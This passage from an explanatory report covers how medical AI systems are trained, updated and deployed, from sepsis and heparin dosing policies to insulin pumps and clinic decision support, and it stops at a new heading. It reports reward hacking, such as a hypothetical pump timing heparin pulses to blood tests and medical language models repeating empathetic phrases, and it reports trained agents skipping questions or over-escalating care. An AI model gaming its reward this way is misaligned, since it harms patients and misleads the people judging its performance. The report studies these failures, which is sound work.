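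|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 53.8% |
| Highest fluid dose | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, and high central venous pressure | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid a patient is carrying.

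Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for each decision in the records that met one of these definitions, then retrained the policy. They had found by trial and error that a 30-point penalty was enough to change the policy's recommendations. Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 decisions that were unsafe by these definitions, the original policy recommended 20,079, and the retrained policy recommended 18,929.

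The study reports that the retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians. The penalty accounts for only part of that difference, because the original policy already made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians. Retraining with the penalty removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6%.

A policy penalized for unsafe doses will still recommend one if the estimated benefit outweighs the penalty. If survival scores +100 and death −100, an estimated increase of more than 15 percentage points in the chance of survival outweighs a 30-point penalty. Such estimates can be far too high for treatments that doctors rarely gave.

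The study's off-policy evaluation is a reason for caution. It valued the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the clinicians' decisions at 0. If the maximum was still 100, a value of 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived, which is hard to believe for sepsis in intensive care.

The hazard definitions are also imperfect. Clinicians gave little or no treatment in more than half of low blood pressure cases, but these patients tended to be less ill, so some doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Other patients were probably near the end of life. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high on purpose after some brain haemorrhages.

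Festor and colleagues tested the policy against written scenarios in past records and did not use it to treat patients. They also did not measure whether patients fared worse after the decisions labelled unsafe. The study therefore shows that a penalty can change recommendations, but it does not show that the penalty makes care safer.

### Reward hacking in a heparin pump

Reward hacking occurs when a system scores well on its reward without achieving the goal behind it. Challen and colleagues imagined a pump that gives a pulse of heparin just before each aPTT test. The numbers in the following example are invented. Staff test the patient's blood at four fixed times a day, and the pump earns +1 for each reading in range and −1 for each reading outside it.

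| | Steady dosing | Pulses before each test |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in range | 20 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Readings in range | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Reward from the four readings | +2 | +4 |
| Reward if every hour counted | +16 | −8 |

The pulses earn twice the reward of steady dosing, although they leave the patient at risk of clotting or bleeding for 16 hours a day. Counting every hour would reverse the ranking, but it would take 24 blood tests a day. Testing at four random times would also reverse it, because the pump could no longer time its pulses to the tests. On average, steady dosing would then earn +2.7 and pulses −1.3. But some tests would come soon after a dose change, before the result reflected the new rate.

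A policy restricted to doses that clinicians commonly gave is unlikely to find this pattern. A pump that can try new patterns and learn from their scores could find it by chance. Challen and colleagues describe the problem in this kind of system.

### Reward hacking in simulated patients

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) produced reward hacking in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. In *Correlated Proxies*, they trained an insulin policy on a proxy reward that put the cost of insulin first, then scored it on a "true" reward that measured health. The policy scored −599,000, far below the −72,600 of an ordinary dosing policy. A policy trained directly on the true reward scored −43,400.

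Under ordinary dosing, the proxy and the true reward tended to rise and fall together, so the proxy looked reasonable. Training then led the policy into situations that ordinary dosing rarely produced, where the two rewards no longer agreed. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true reward under an ordinary policy, but training on the proxy leads to a lower true reward than that policy achieves.

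A flawed reward does not always do this. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an earlier study that included the glucose case, tested nine flawed rewards in several simulated settings, and five of them lowered the true reward. Putting cost before health is also an obvious flaw in a pump's reward, so the size of the drop in the glucose simulator is weak evidence about more careful designs.

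One remedy is to keep the new policy close to ordinary practice. Laidlaw and colleagues first limited how far each dose could depart from the ordinary one. The limit prevented the collapse, but the best scores, between −73,400 and −74,800, were no better than those of ordinary dosing. Repeatedly giving slightly less insulin can still push glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They had more success limiting how far the patients' condition and doses, taken together, departed from what ordinary dosing produced. The policy maximises

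$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)}$$

where $J$ is its average proxy reward, $\mu_\pi$ is how often each combination of condition and dose occurs under the new policy, and $\mu_0$ is how often it occurs under the ordinary one. The $\chi^2$ term grows quickly when the new policy makes a rare situation common. Suppose, looking only at glucose, that patients have dangerously low levels 1% of the time under ordinary dosing. A policy that raises this to 2% has a square-root term of about 0.1, while one that raises it to 20% has a term of about 1.9. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this counts against the reward.

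With this method, the policy scored −47,600, close to the result of training on the true reward. This is a best case because the researchers reported the weight that gave the highest true reward, which a hospital could not measure so directly. The method also keeps the policy close to what doctors do now, so it could rule out a better treatment that differs greatly.

Developers of medical language models report milder problems. In *Doctor-R1* (2025), a model learning to question patients began to repeat empathetic statements, which raised its empathy score but conveyed little information. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. The developers then penalised any diagnosis that also matched most of the similar but wrong diagnoses for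 that case.

### Agents that stop asking too soon

Training can also go wrong even when good care earns the highest possible reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained MedGemma, a medical language model, on three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for more medication, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing how intensively to treat a patient with a blood thinner. The model starts with an incomplete case, asks about one finding at a time, then commits to an action.

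The reward is a score for the action minus 0.03 for each question, so an action that scores 0.90 after three questions gets a reward of 0.81. Murphy and Saenz knew every probability in the simulator, so they could calculate the best strategy exactly. That strategy uses an average of 3.9 questions for chest and abdominal pain.

The researchers compared three ways of training. Outcome-only training uses just this reward. Dense training adds credit for each answer that reduces uncertainty about the patient's condition. The third method trains questioning and deciding separately. They judged every model by the original reward. The table gives the results for 60 new cases of chest or abdominal pain.

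| Training | Average reward | Average in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
| Dense | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Separate questioning and deciding | 0.304 | 0.158 | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward, but the model asked fewer questions and did worse in high-risk cases. For one patient with abdominal pain, the best strategy is to ask four questions and start emergency treatment, which gives a reward of 0.83. After outcome-only training, the model most often asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which gave a reward of 0.17.

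Unlike the heparin pump's reward, this one does not favour bad care, since the best strategy under it is to ask twice as many questions as the trained model did. The model probably learned to ask too few because dropping a question avoids a 0.03 penalty every time, while asking it helps only some patients, and a single final score does not show which question mattered.

Only two of the 60 cases were high-risk, so the differences in that column could easily be chance. The evidence for dense rewards is better in the 35 moderate-risk cases. Averaged over three training runs, the model came close to the best possible reward at least once in 12 attempts in 67% of these cases with dense training and 38% with outcome-only training.

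Dense credit did not help much with medication requests. After learning from worked examples, the model asked 2.8 questions per case and earned a reward of 0.195 in high-risk cases. Outcome-only training then cut the questions to 1.3 and the high-risk reward to 0.032, although the average reward across all cases rose. With dense credit, the high-risk reward was only 0.043.

Murphy and Saenz warn that an agent like this could silently skip a check of kidney function, and that an emergency agent could appear safe by escalating a wide range of cases. They did not measure how often either happened. The closest result to the second risk came from the blood-thinner task, where training on outcomes alone led the model to stop after one question 91% of the time. Its results for patients at high risk of clots improved, but this was because it treated aggressively with little information.

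Dense credit also needs the right weight. In the blood-thinner task, a useful answer reduces uncertainty by about 0.33 on the study's scale. A weight of 0.1 turns this into 0.033 points, just above the penalty for asking a question. With that weight, the model averaged 2.7 questions, close to the ideal number. It averaged 1.2 with a weight of 0.03 and 4.1 with a weight of 0.2. Even at 0.1, the average reward was slightly lower than with outcome-only training.

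All of these patients were simulated, clinicians had not validated the scores for each action, and most of the results come from a single training run. The study is useful evidence about how training can fail, but it can't show how often a deployed agent would fail in these ways.

### Unsafe exploration

Murphy and Saenz also removed every high-risk example from one model's initial training. The model then never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce. A system has to try the missing action to learn it, which on a ward means experimenting on patients.

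Suppose a heparin pump chooses among six dose bands every hour and picks one at random 5% of the time to learn. Each patient would get an average of 1.2 random doses a day. On a ward with 30 patients on heparin, about six random doses a day would come from the highest band, whatever the patients' risk of bleeding.

There is much less evidence that this happens in medicine than there is for reward hacking. Challen and colleagues gave a hypothetical case. The AI Clinician, OVISS and GLUCOSE all learned from old records, so none of them explored by trying treatments on patients or could correct its mistakes that way.

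Cautious exploration is a compromise in which a pump might try only doses next to the usual one, and only in patients with a low risk of bleeding. This slows learning, because similar doses have similar effects. If one dose puts 80% of patients in range and another 90%, about 200 patients per dose are enough to detect the difference reliably. If the second dose puts 85% in range, it takes about 900 per dose. The results also might not apply to patients with a higher risk of bleeding.

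### Hard limits and their costs

Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, describe the usual order of preference in safety engineering. Engineers first try to make the design itself safe, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings to users only when neither is possible. Improving the reward is an attempt at a safer design, while a hard dose limit is a safeguard. The limit works whatever the system has learned, so it is especially useful against unsafe exploration.

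A limit can also be stricter than a penalty. A rule that blocked the highest vasopressor dose for every patient with high blood pressure would prevent the AI Clinician from recommending it to them, whereas the 30-point penalty only discouraged that recommendation. But the rule would also block the dose for a patient who needed high blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage. A maximum dose would not stop the heparin pump's pulses either, if each pulse stayed below it. Laidlaw and colleagues note more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

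Developers can avoid writing a reward by inferring one from clinicians' past decisions, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, cautions that the method assumes those decisions were optimal. If used for the AI Clinician, the method could teach the policy to leave low blood pressure untreated, as clinicians did in more than half of such cases.

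Two of Festor and colleagues' four hazards are failures to treat, which a maximum dose cannot prevent. A hard rule against them would have to require fluid or a vasopressor whenever blood pressure was low, even for a dying patient whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Steimers and Schneider suggest having a person check a system's output when its uncertainty is high. This would suit these cases better than a fixed rule if the system detects its uncertainty and a clinician is free to respond.

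## Learning after deployment: updates, feedback loops and preapproved changes

The AI Clinician, OVISS and GLUCOSE all finished learning before anyone could use them on a ward. A system that stays in use for years may become less accurate, because diseases become rarer, laboratories replace equipment and doctors adopt new treatments. Either people have to update it or it has to update itself. Either way, the new data come from patients whose care the system may already have changed.

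### Four kinds of update

Recalibration changes only the conversion from a model's score to a risk. In the veterans' hospitals, where kidney injury became rarer, multiplying every patient's predicted odds by about 0.79 would have lowered the predicted risks to match without changing the patients' order. Recalibration needs few records and is easy to check, but it cannot correct a poor ranking.

In periodic retraining, developers fit the whole model again to newer records and release the result as a new version. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency-department data from 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients would need admission. In simulated use from 2018 to 2023, its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and slightly higher, at 0.893, with retraining every six months. Retraining every three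 months brought no further gain (0.892).

The unchanged model ranked patients slightly better in those six years than in its training data, where its AUROC was 0.860. Yet its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, which a hospital monitoring only the AUROC would have missed.

Retraining can also destroy abilities that the earlier version had, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training a neural network further on new records alone changes the weights that encoded what it had learned before. Retraining from scratch avoids this only if the developers keep the old records. If a hospital has seen 200 cases of a rare complication in ten years, a version trained on the latest year would have about 20 of them to learn from, and its overall accuracy would barely change if it began to miss the complication. A sensible precaution is to test every new version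 on a fixed set of old and rare cases before release.

A system can also update itself while in use, either from all its patients together or separately for each patient. In both designs, people approve the update method beforehand but not the individual updates.

| Update | What changes | Who approves it | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The conversion from score to risk | Hospital analysts or the maker, each time | One correction may not suit every group of patients |
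| Periodic retraining | The whole model, at each release | The maker or hospital, before each release | The new version may lose rare cases or learn from distorted records |
| Online updating across patients | A policy that all patients share | People approve the method in advance | One batch of bad data can affect everyone |
| Adaptation to one patient | That patient's own policy | People approve the method in advance | One patient supplies little data, and nobody can test the later policy beforehand |

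If the software is a regulated medical device, the regulator may have to agree to a change as well.

### How a successful treatment misleads the next version

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and the hospital treats anyone whose risk is above 30%. Treatment halves the number who deteriorate, from 400 to 200.

The hospital's records now contain 1,000 patients with these symptoms, of whom 20% deteriorated. A model retrained on these records estimates the risk at 20%, which is below the threshold, so the next 1,000 patients get no treatment and 400 of them deteriorate. The hospital is using the risk for treated patients to decide whether to treat new ones. This error occurs even though the records are accurate and the algorithm worked as designed.

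If the developers always retrain on the latest records, the next version estimates 40% again and restores the treatment, so care alternates with each release. Adding older records only delays the error. Once the records include 1,000 untreated patients at 40% and 1,000 treated patients at 20%, the average is 30%, which no longer exceeds the threshold.

One remedy is to record who was treated and train the model to predict the risk without treatment. That requires untreated patients of the same kind, and a hospital that acts on every alarm has hardly any. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses another remedy, giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This limits the data the system can learn from, and in the example the loss would be severe, because leaving out the treated patients altogether would remove every high-risk patient since the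 alarm began.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated such effects with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how well treatment worked and how often clinicians followed the model. After a single retraining, a mortality model set to catch 90% of deaths lost 9% to 39% specificity.

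In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom die, a loss in that range, such as a fall in specificity from 80% to 60%, would double the false alarms from 180 to 360.

Models can also interfere with one another. When the researchers built the mortality model on the assumption that hospitals were already using a model for acute kidney injury, it lost 8% to 15% specificity, even though it had never been retrained. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

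These ranges are wide because the result depends on how well the treatment works and how often clinicians act, and hospitals rarely know either in advance. The simulation covered only models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that preserved performance in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track the people affected by model predictions. Without such a record, nobody can later separate the effect of the disease from that of the alarm.

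### Harm that improves the measured performance

In those simulations the models' performance fell, which a hospital could notice. But *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those a model predicts will live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

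Invented numbers make the effect visible. There are 100 patients in each group, and at first everyone gets radiotherapy.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model now appears better at telling the groups apart. A calibration check would reveal the problem, because the model predicts 50% survival for a group in which 30% survive.

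A model can be well calibrated without benefiting patients, though. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to act on it, using the model has not changed outcomes. Either treatment decisions stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

A rise in AUROC can also accompany a benefit to patients. If the hospital had previously given radiotherapy to nobody, a rule that offered it only to patients with a good outlook could have helped some of them and raised the AUROC too. Whether a rise reflects harm or benefit therefore depends on what doctors did before, and the model's historical accuracy is not enough to tell which.

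The proof uses a very simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. It shows that such harm is possible but does not measure how common it is. Some real decisions have the same structure. For example, doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating people with a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant have less than a 10% chance of survival, so the hospital stops offering them ECMO. Fewer of them may then survive, which seems to confirm the prediction.

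### When the records are out of date

If better equipment could now save a quarter of the patients in the ECMO case, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them would have received the treatment. Even a model retrained every month would keep reproducing the old result.

Sudden changes in medical practice cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a hospital trains its treatment model on the last five years of records, and a new guideline replaces one antibiotic with another. Six months after the change, only a tenth of the records in that five-year window were made under the new guideline. Training on the last year alone would raise the share to half, but would lose the rare cases in the older data. If doctors also tend to accept the software's advice, they will keep prescribing the old drug, and the newest records will contain the old practice too.

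A rule in front of the model could block the old drug at once, but the model would still have no outcome data for estimating how well the new drug works. Challen and colleagues also note that retraining in response to new knowledge requires costly updates to the reference data.

Reinforcement learning adds another form of this problem. The policy that Lim and colleagues trained excludes doses that clinicians rarely choose, so if a guideline introduced a new heparin dose, the policy could not recommend it until enough clinicians had used it. Frequent updating cannot be the remedy in both the antibiotic and deterioration examples, because the hospital needs the system to change quickly in the first, but in the second a quick change withdrew a treatment that worked.

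### Online learning in mobile-health trials

Some reinforcement-learning systems learn while people use them. Most of the trials involve phone apps that decide when to send a message, for example to encourage exercise, help with pain or support people who want to stop smoking. A badly timed message can annoy people enough that they delete the app, but it is unlikely to injure anyone, so researchers can experiment in ways that would be indefensible when dosing a drug such as heparin.

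*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four deployments of HeartSteps, an app that promotes physical activity. The first involved sedentary adults in the Midwest of the United States, the next two involved people with mildly raised blood pressure, and the fourth involved adults with obesity. Researchers updated the system between deployments. Within a clinical trial, the learning algorithm may change the policy every week, but researchers usually have to specify the algorithm beforehand and leave it unchanged, because changing it midway can invalidate the results.

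*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how this works. It describes Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. After a ten-person pilot, described in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), the main trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each participant had a toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm chose whether to send a prompt before the person's usual brushing time.

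The algorithm is a contextual bandit, which chooses an action for the present situation without modelling the whole chain of later states. The researchers adjusted its reward to allow roughly for later effects, such as people tiring of prompts. The probability of sending a prompt in situation $s$ is

$$\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)}\left[\rho\left(f(s)^\top\beta\right)\right]$$

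Here $f(s)$ consists of the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts, whether the person opened the app the day before, and a constant. The weights $\beta$ turn these into the expected gain from a prompt, and $\rho$ converts that gain into a probability. $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the current estimate of the weights and its uncertainty.

In the classical form of this method, Thompson sampling, $\rho$ is 1 for any positive gain and 0 otherwise. If the estimated gain is 2 points with a standard deviation of 4, the algorithm sends a prompt 69% of the time. Once more data have reduced the standard deviation to 1, it sends one 98% of the time. The algorithm experiments less as its estimate becomes more precise. Oralytics uses a smoother $\rho$, which makes its behaviour easier to replicate.

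Every Sunday morning, the algorithm updated its estimates using all participants' data. The researchers pooled the data because each person supplies only 140 decisions. In a simulator built from the trial, pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. The 0.3-second difference is larger than chance would explain but too small to matter for dental health, although Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile.

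The safeguards dealt mainly with broken software. Each morning the system prepared a 70-day schedule, so a phone that missed an update could follow the last schedule it had received. If the system could not build a schedule from the person's data, it chose prompts at random with a probability of 50%. It stored faulty data but kept them out of the weekly update.

All three fallbacks were used. The learning service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. On other days it could not read its own database or obtain data from the app. Like the changed drug code that disabled the amiodarone reminder, these faults lay in the systems around the decision logic. A separate engineering fault saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave them out of the analysis.

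*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) sorts the algorithms' problems by severity. Red problems harm participants' experience or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone gets far too many prompts. Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green problems need to be recorded so that analysts can account for them later. A fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one. Some red problems are still found late, because nobody can tell that a person has had too many prompts in a week until much of the week has passed.

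To test whether the Oralytics algorithm had learned anything real, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with prompts set to have no effect in that situation. They then compared the simulated estimates with those from the trial. They found convincing evidence that prompts helped in the evening when someone had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They also found convincing evidence that prompts did not help in the morning when someone was brushing almost ideally, had received more prompts and had opened the app.

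In another situation, a morning after poor brushing, the estimated effect of prompts rose during the trial, as if the algorithm were learning that they worked. But simulations in which prompts had no effect produced much the same rise, so noise alone could explain it.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can learn from people during a trial, but it does not establish that the participants' teeth benefited. Everyone received the app, so there was no comparison group, and Trella and colleagues left the main health analyses to separate work. They planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025. The trial of MiWaves, an app to reduce cannabis use, also had no comparison group. Its 122 participants, aged 18 to 25, each used the app for 30 days in 2024 while the algorithm updated daily. The algorithm's reward was engagement with the app, which could rise without any fall in cannabis use.

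*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes ADAPT, a trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. It will give 75 people activity suggestions for 36 weeks, using an algorithm that adapts to each person separately. The algorithm will make decisions twice a day from Monday to Saturday, but its reward will come from a weekly survey of how the person feels about being active. Each person will therefore have up to 432 decisions but only 36 weekly outcomes, some of which will be missing because people skip surveys.

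To cope with so little data, the researchers start each person's policy from the results of an earlier trial and use measurements taken during the week, such as step counts, to help work out which suggestions mattered. They also model the burden of too many suggestions, which may reduce a person's interest weeks later. During the first week the algorithm sends suggestions at random half the time. After that it keeps the probability of sending one between 10% and 90%, however strong the evidence becomes. A person whom suggestions never help would still get about one a week, unless they turned them off. On a phone this is a minor burden to accept so that the algorithm can keep learning, but a permanent 10% chance of giving the worse dose of a vasopressor would be unacceptable.

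### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, a maker that changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to submit a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on certain changes with the FDA beforehand. In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the agency asks for three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

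A plan for a sepsis monitor might allow the maker to retrain it twice a year on the same inputs. It might permit the release of a retrained version only if sensitivity stayed at or above 80% and the share of alarms that were true did not fall. Extending the monitor to children would be outside the plan and need a new application.

The plan can still let a harmful update through if its tests are inadequate, as the deterioration example shows. The retrained model predicts a risk of 20%, and 20% of such patients in the recent records did deteriorate. It would pass a calibration test on those records, and after its release the hospital would withdraw a treatment that worked. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring in the FDA's guiding principles for change control plans seems to focus on predictive performance, which cannot protect patients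 from harmful self-fulfilling predictions. A stronger protocol would also track how treatment decisions and patients' outcomes change after each release, and would restore the previous version if outcomes worsened.

A device with an authorised plan does not necessarily learn continuously. The FDA's guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people release by hand, but a maker can use a plan only for scheduled retraining, with staff approving every version. The number of authorised plans therefore does not show how many devices learn without a release step. Marketing is no more reliable, as Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor illustrates.

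### Whether a deployed system should keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many reinforcement-learning systems should never stop learning. Their argument applies to systems that are too limited to find the best possible policy and that still receive a trustworthy reward after release. They say the world around such a system keeps changing, partly because of the system's own actions. People's goals shift, and situations arise that were not in the training data. A fixed policy then gets steadily worse until someone notices and retrains it.

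Their examples come from outside medicine. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and each cycle of release and data collection takes about two hours. With this method it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from completed rides and brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue.

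Both systems succeeded, but they learn under conditions that hospitals seldom have. A programmer accepts or ignores a suggestion within seconds and can delete a bad one. In sepsis treatment, the reward may take 90 days to arrive, and a fatal dose cannot be reversed. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument fails if the reward is missing or unreliable. Faster measures, such as blood pressure, are unreliable rewards.

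The argument for locked versions is that a hospital can test the exact system it will use with patients, catalogue its failures and trace a harmful recommendation to a known version. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is not safer when conditions change, because it either deteriorates or depends on people to intervene. This objection is fair for a model that nobody ever updates, but much weaker for scheduled retraining, which they accept as a form of adaptation. Their remaining objection is that people, not the system, decide when to update. In medicine, that decision is also a chance to notice that a new version would stop recommending a useful treatment.

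In the admission simulation, retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six, which gives some support to the slower approach. But the simulation tested predictions on past patients, so it could not show what happens when doctors act on those predictions. Oralytics and MiWaves cannot settle the dispute either, because neither trial had a group with a locked policy.

A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to a locked version, a version that people retrain and approve twice a year, or a version that updates itself. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this kind of cluster trial to find out whether a prediction model helps patients. For fast outcomes such as blood glucose, a single hospital could alternate between versions from week to week, much as Lyft did to validate its system. Alternating would work badly for survival, because a patient might be treated under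 several versions.

Such a trial would have to be large. The estimate of 4,600 patients for a sepsis trial assumes that researchers randomise patients individually. If they randomise hospitals instead, with 100 patients in each and slightly similar outcomes within a hospital (an intraclass correlation of 0.01), they would need about twice as many patients, roughly 9,200 in 92 hospitals, to compare only two of the three versions. The trial would also have to last long enough to include a real change in practice, when a self-updating system should have its greatest advantage. If the system did better only in the months after such a change, hospitals could get most of the benefit by retraining a locked model whenever a guideline changes.

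## From advice to action: agents in 2025 and 2026

Autonomous treatment has been used longest in type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin. When Challen and colleagues imagined a learning insulin pump in 2019, patients in the United States had already spent about two years wearing pumps that adjusted the insulin rate automatically. Those pumps relied on control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots.

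### Insulin pumps that set their own dose

An automated insulin delivery system has a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every five minutes, an algorithm that calculates how much insulin to give, and a pump that delivers each dose without anyone approving it.

Control-IQ, the algorithm in a pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care, forecasts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it leaves the background insulin rate alone if the forecast is between 112.5 and 160 mg/dL. It raises the rate if the forecast is above that range, lowers it if the forecast is below, and stops insulin if the forecast is under 70. When the forecast passes 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour. Suppose the forecast is 200 for a woman whose glucose falls by 45 for each unit of insulin. Bringing her down to 110 would take 2 units. The pump gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units,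 which leaves a margin in case the forecast is wrong, because insulin can't be removed once it has been given.

Omnipod 5 and several other systems use model predictive control. In simplified form, the algorithm looks for the series of doses $u_1,\dots,u_N$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(\hat g_k-g^*\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(u_k-u_b\right)^2$$

where $\hat g_k$ is the predicted glucose at step $k$, $g^*$ is the target, $u_b$ is the wearer's usual dose and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from it. The pump gives only the first dose in the series. Five minutes later it takes a new reading and solves the problem again, so it keeps correcting its own forecast.

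The formula resembles a reward with the sign reversed. The difference is that engineers supply the model of how insulin lowers glucose, whereas the algorithms behind the AI Clinician and GLUCOSE estimated the effects of doses from old records.

Some insulin pumps adapt to the wearer. Omnipod 5 updates its estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs at each pod change, about every three days. The bionic pancreas starts with only the wearer's body weight, then adjusts its background, correction and meal doses. This is a narrow kind of continuous learning, because the pump changes a few numbers in a fixed formula for one person.

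The trial evidence for automated insulin delivery is much stronger than for any reinforcement-learning policy in sepsis. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people to Control-IQ or to a pump and sensor without automatic control. Time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% without it, an adjusted difference of 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) reported results from a trial with 326 participants. Average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over roughly three months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the bionic pancreas and did not change with standard care.

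These systems still need help from the wearer. Insulin given under the skin acts more slowly than food raises glucose, so people have to enter meals into the pump, and exercise can lower glucose faster than the pump can respond. The set that carries insulin into the body can also fail. After this happened, one person in the Control-IQ group developed diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous effect of too little insulin.

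Insulin dosing suits automation better than most medical decisions do. It relies on one main measurement, which arrives every five minutes, and a dose shows its effect within hours.

### Language models in live care

A language-model agent works with much less structured information. It can question a patient in ordinary language, search a record, query a pharmacy database and take several steps towards a result. This makes it useful for tasks that cannot be reduced to one sensor and one drug, but engineers cannot test it across its whole range of inputs the way they can test a glucose forecast.

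Most language models in clinics advise rather than act. One of the largest tests in live care took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, leaves every decision to the clinician. It runs in the background while the clinician fills in the record, and sends the notes to an OpenAI model. AI Consult shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern, and red for something the clinician should review before continuing.

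In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported having recovered.

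The raters judged what clinicians had written, so part of the improvement could be better notes. OpenAI also took part in the study of its own model. The study is still better evidence than written test cases, because it involved busy clinicians and real patients. The researchers add that the benefit depended on fitting the tool into the clinics' routine and actively encouraging clinicians to use it. The history of alerts shows a similar pattern.

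### How an AI renews a prescription in Utah

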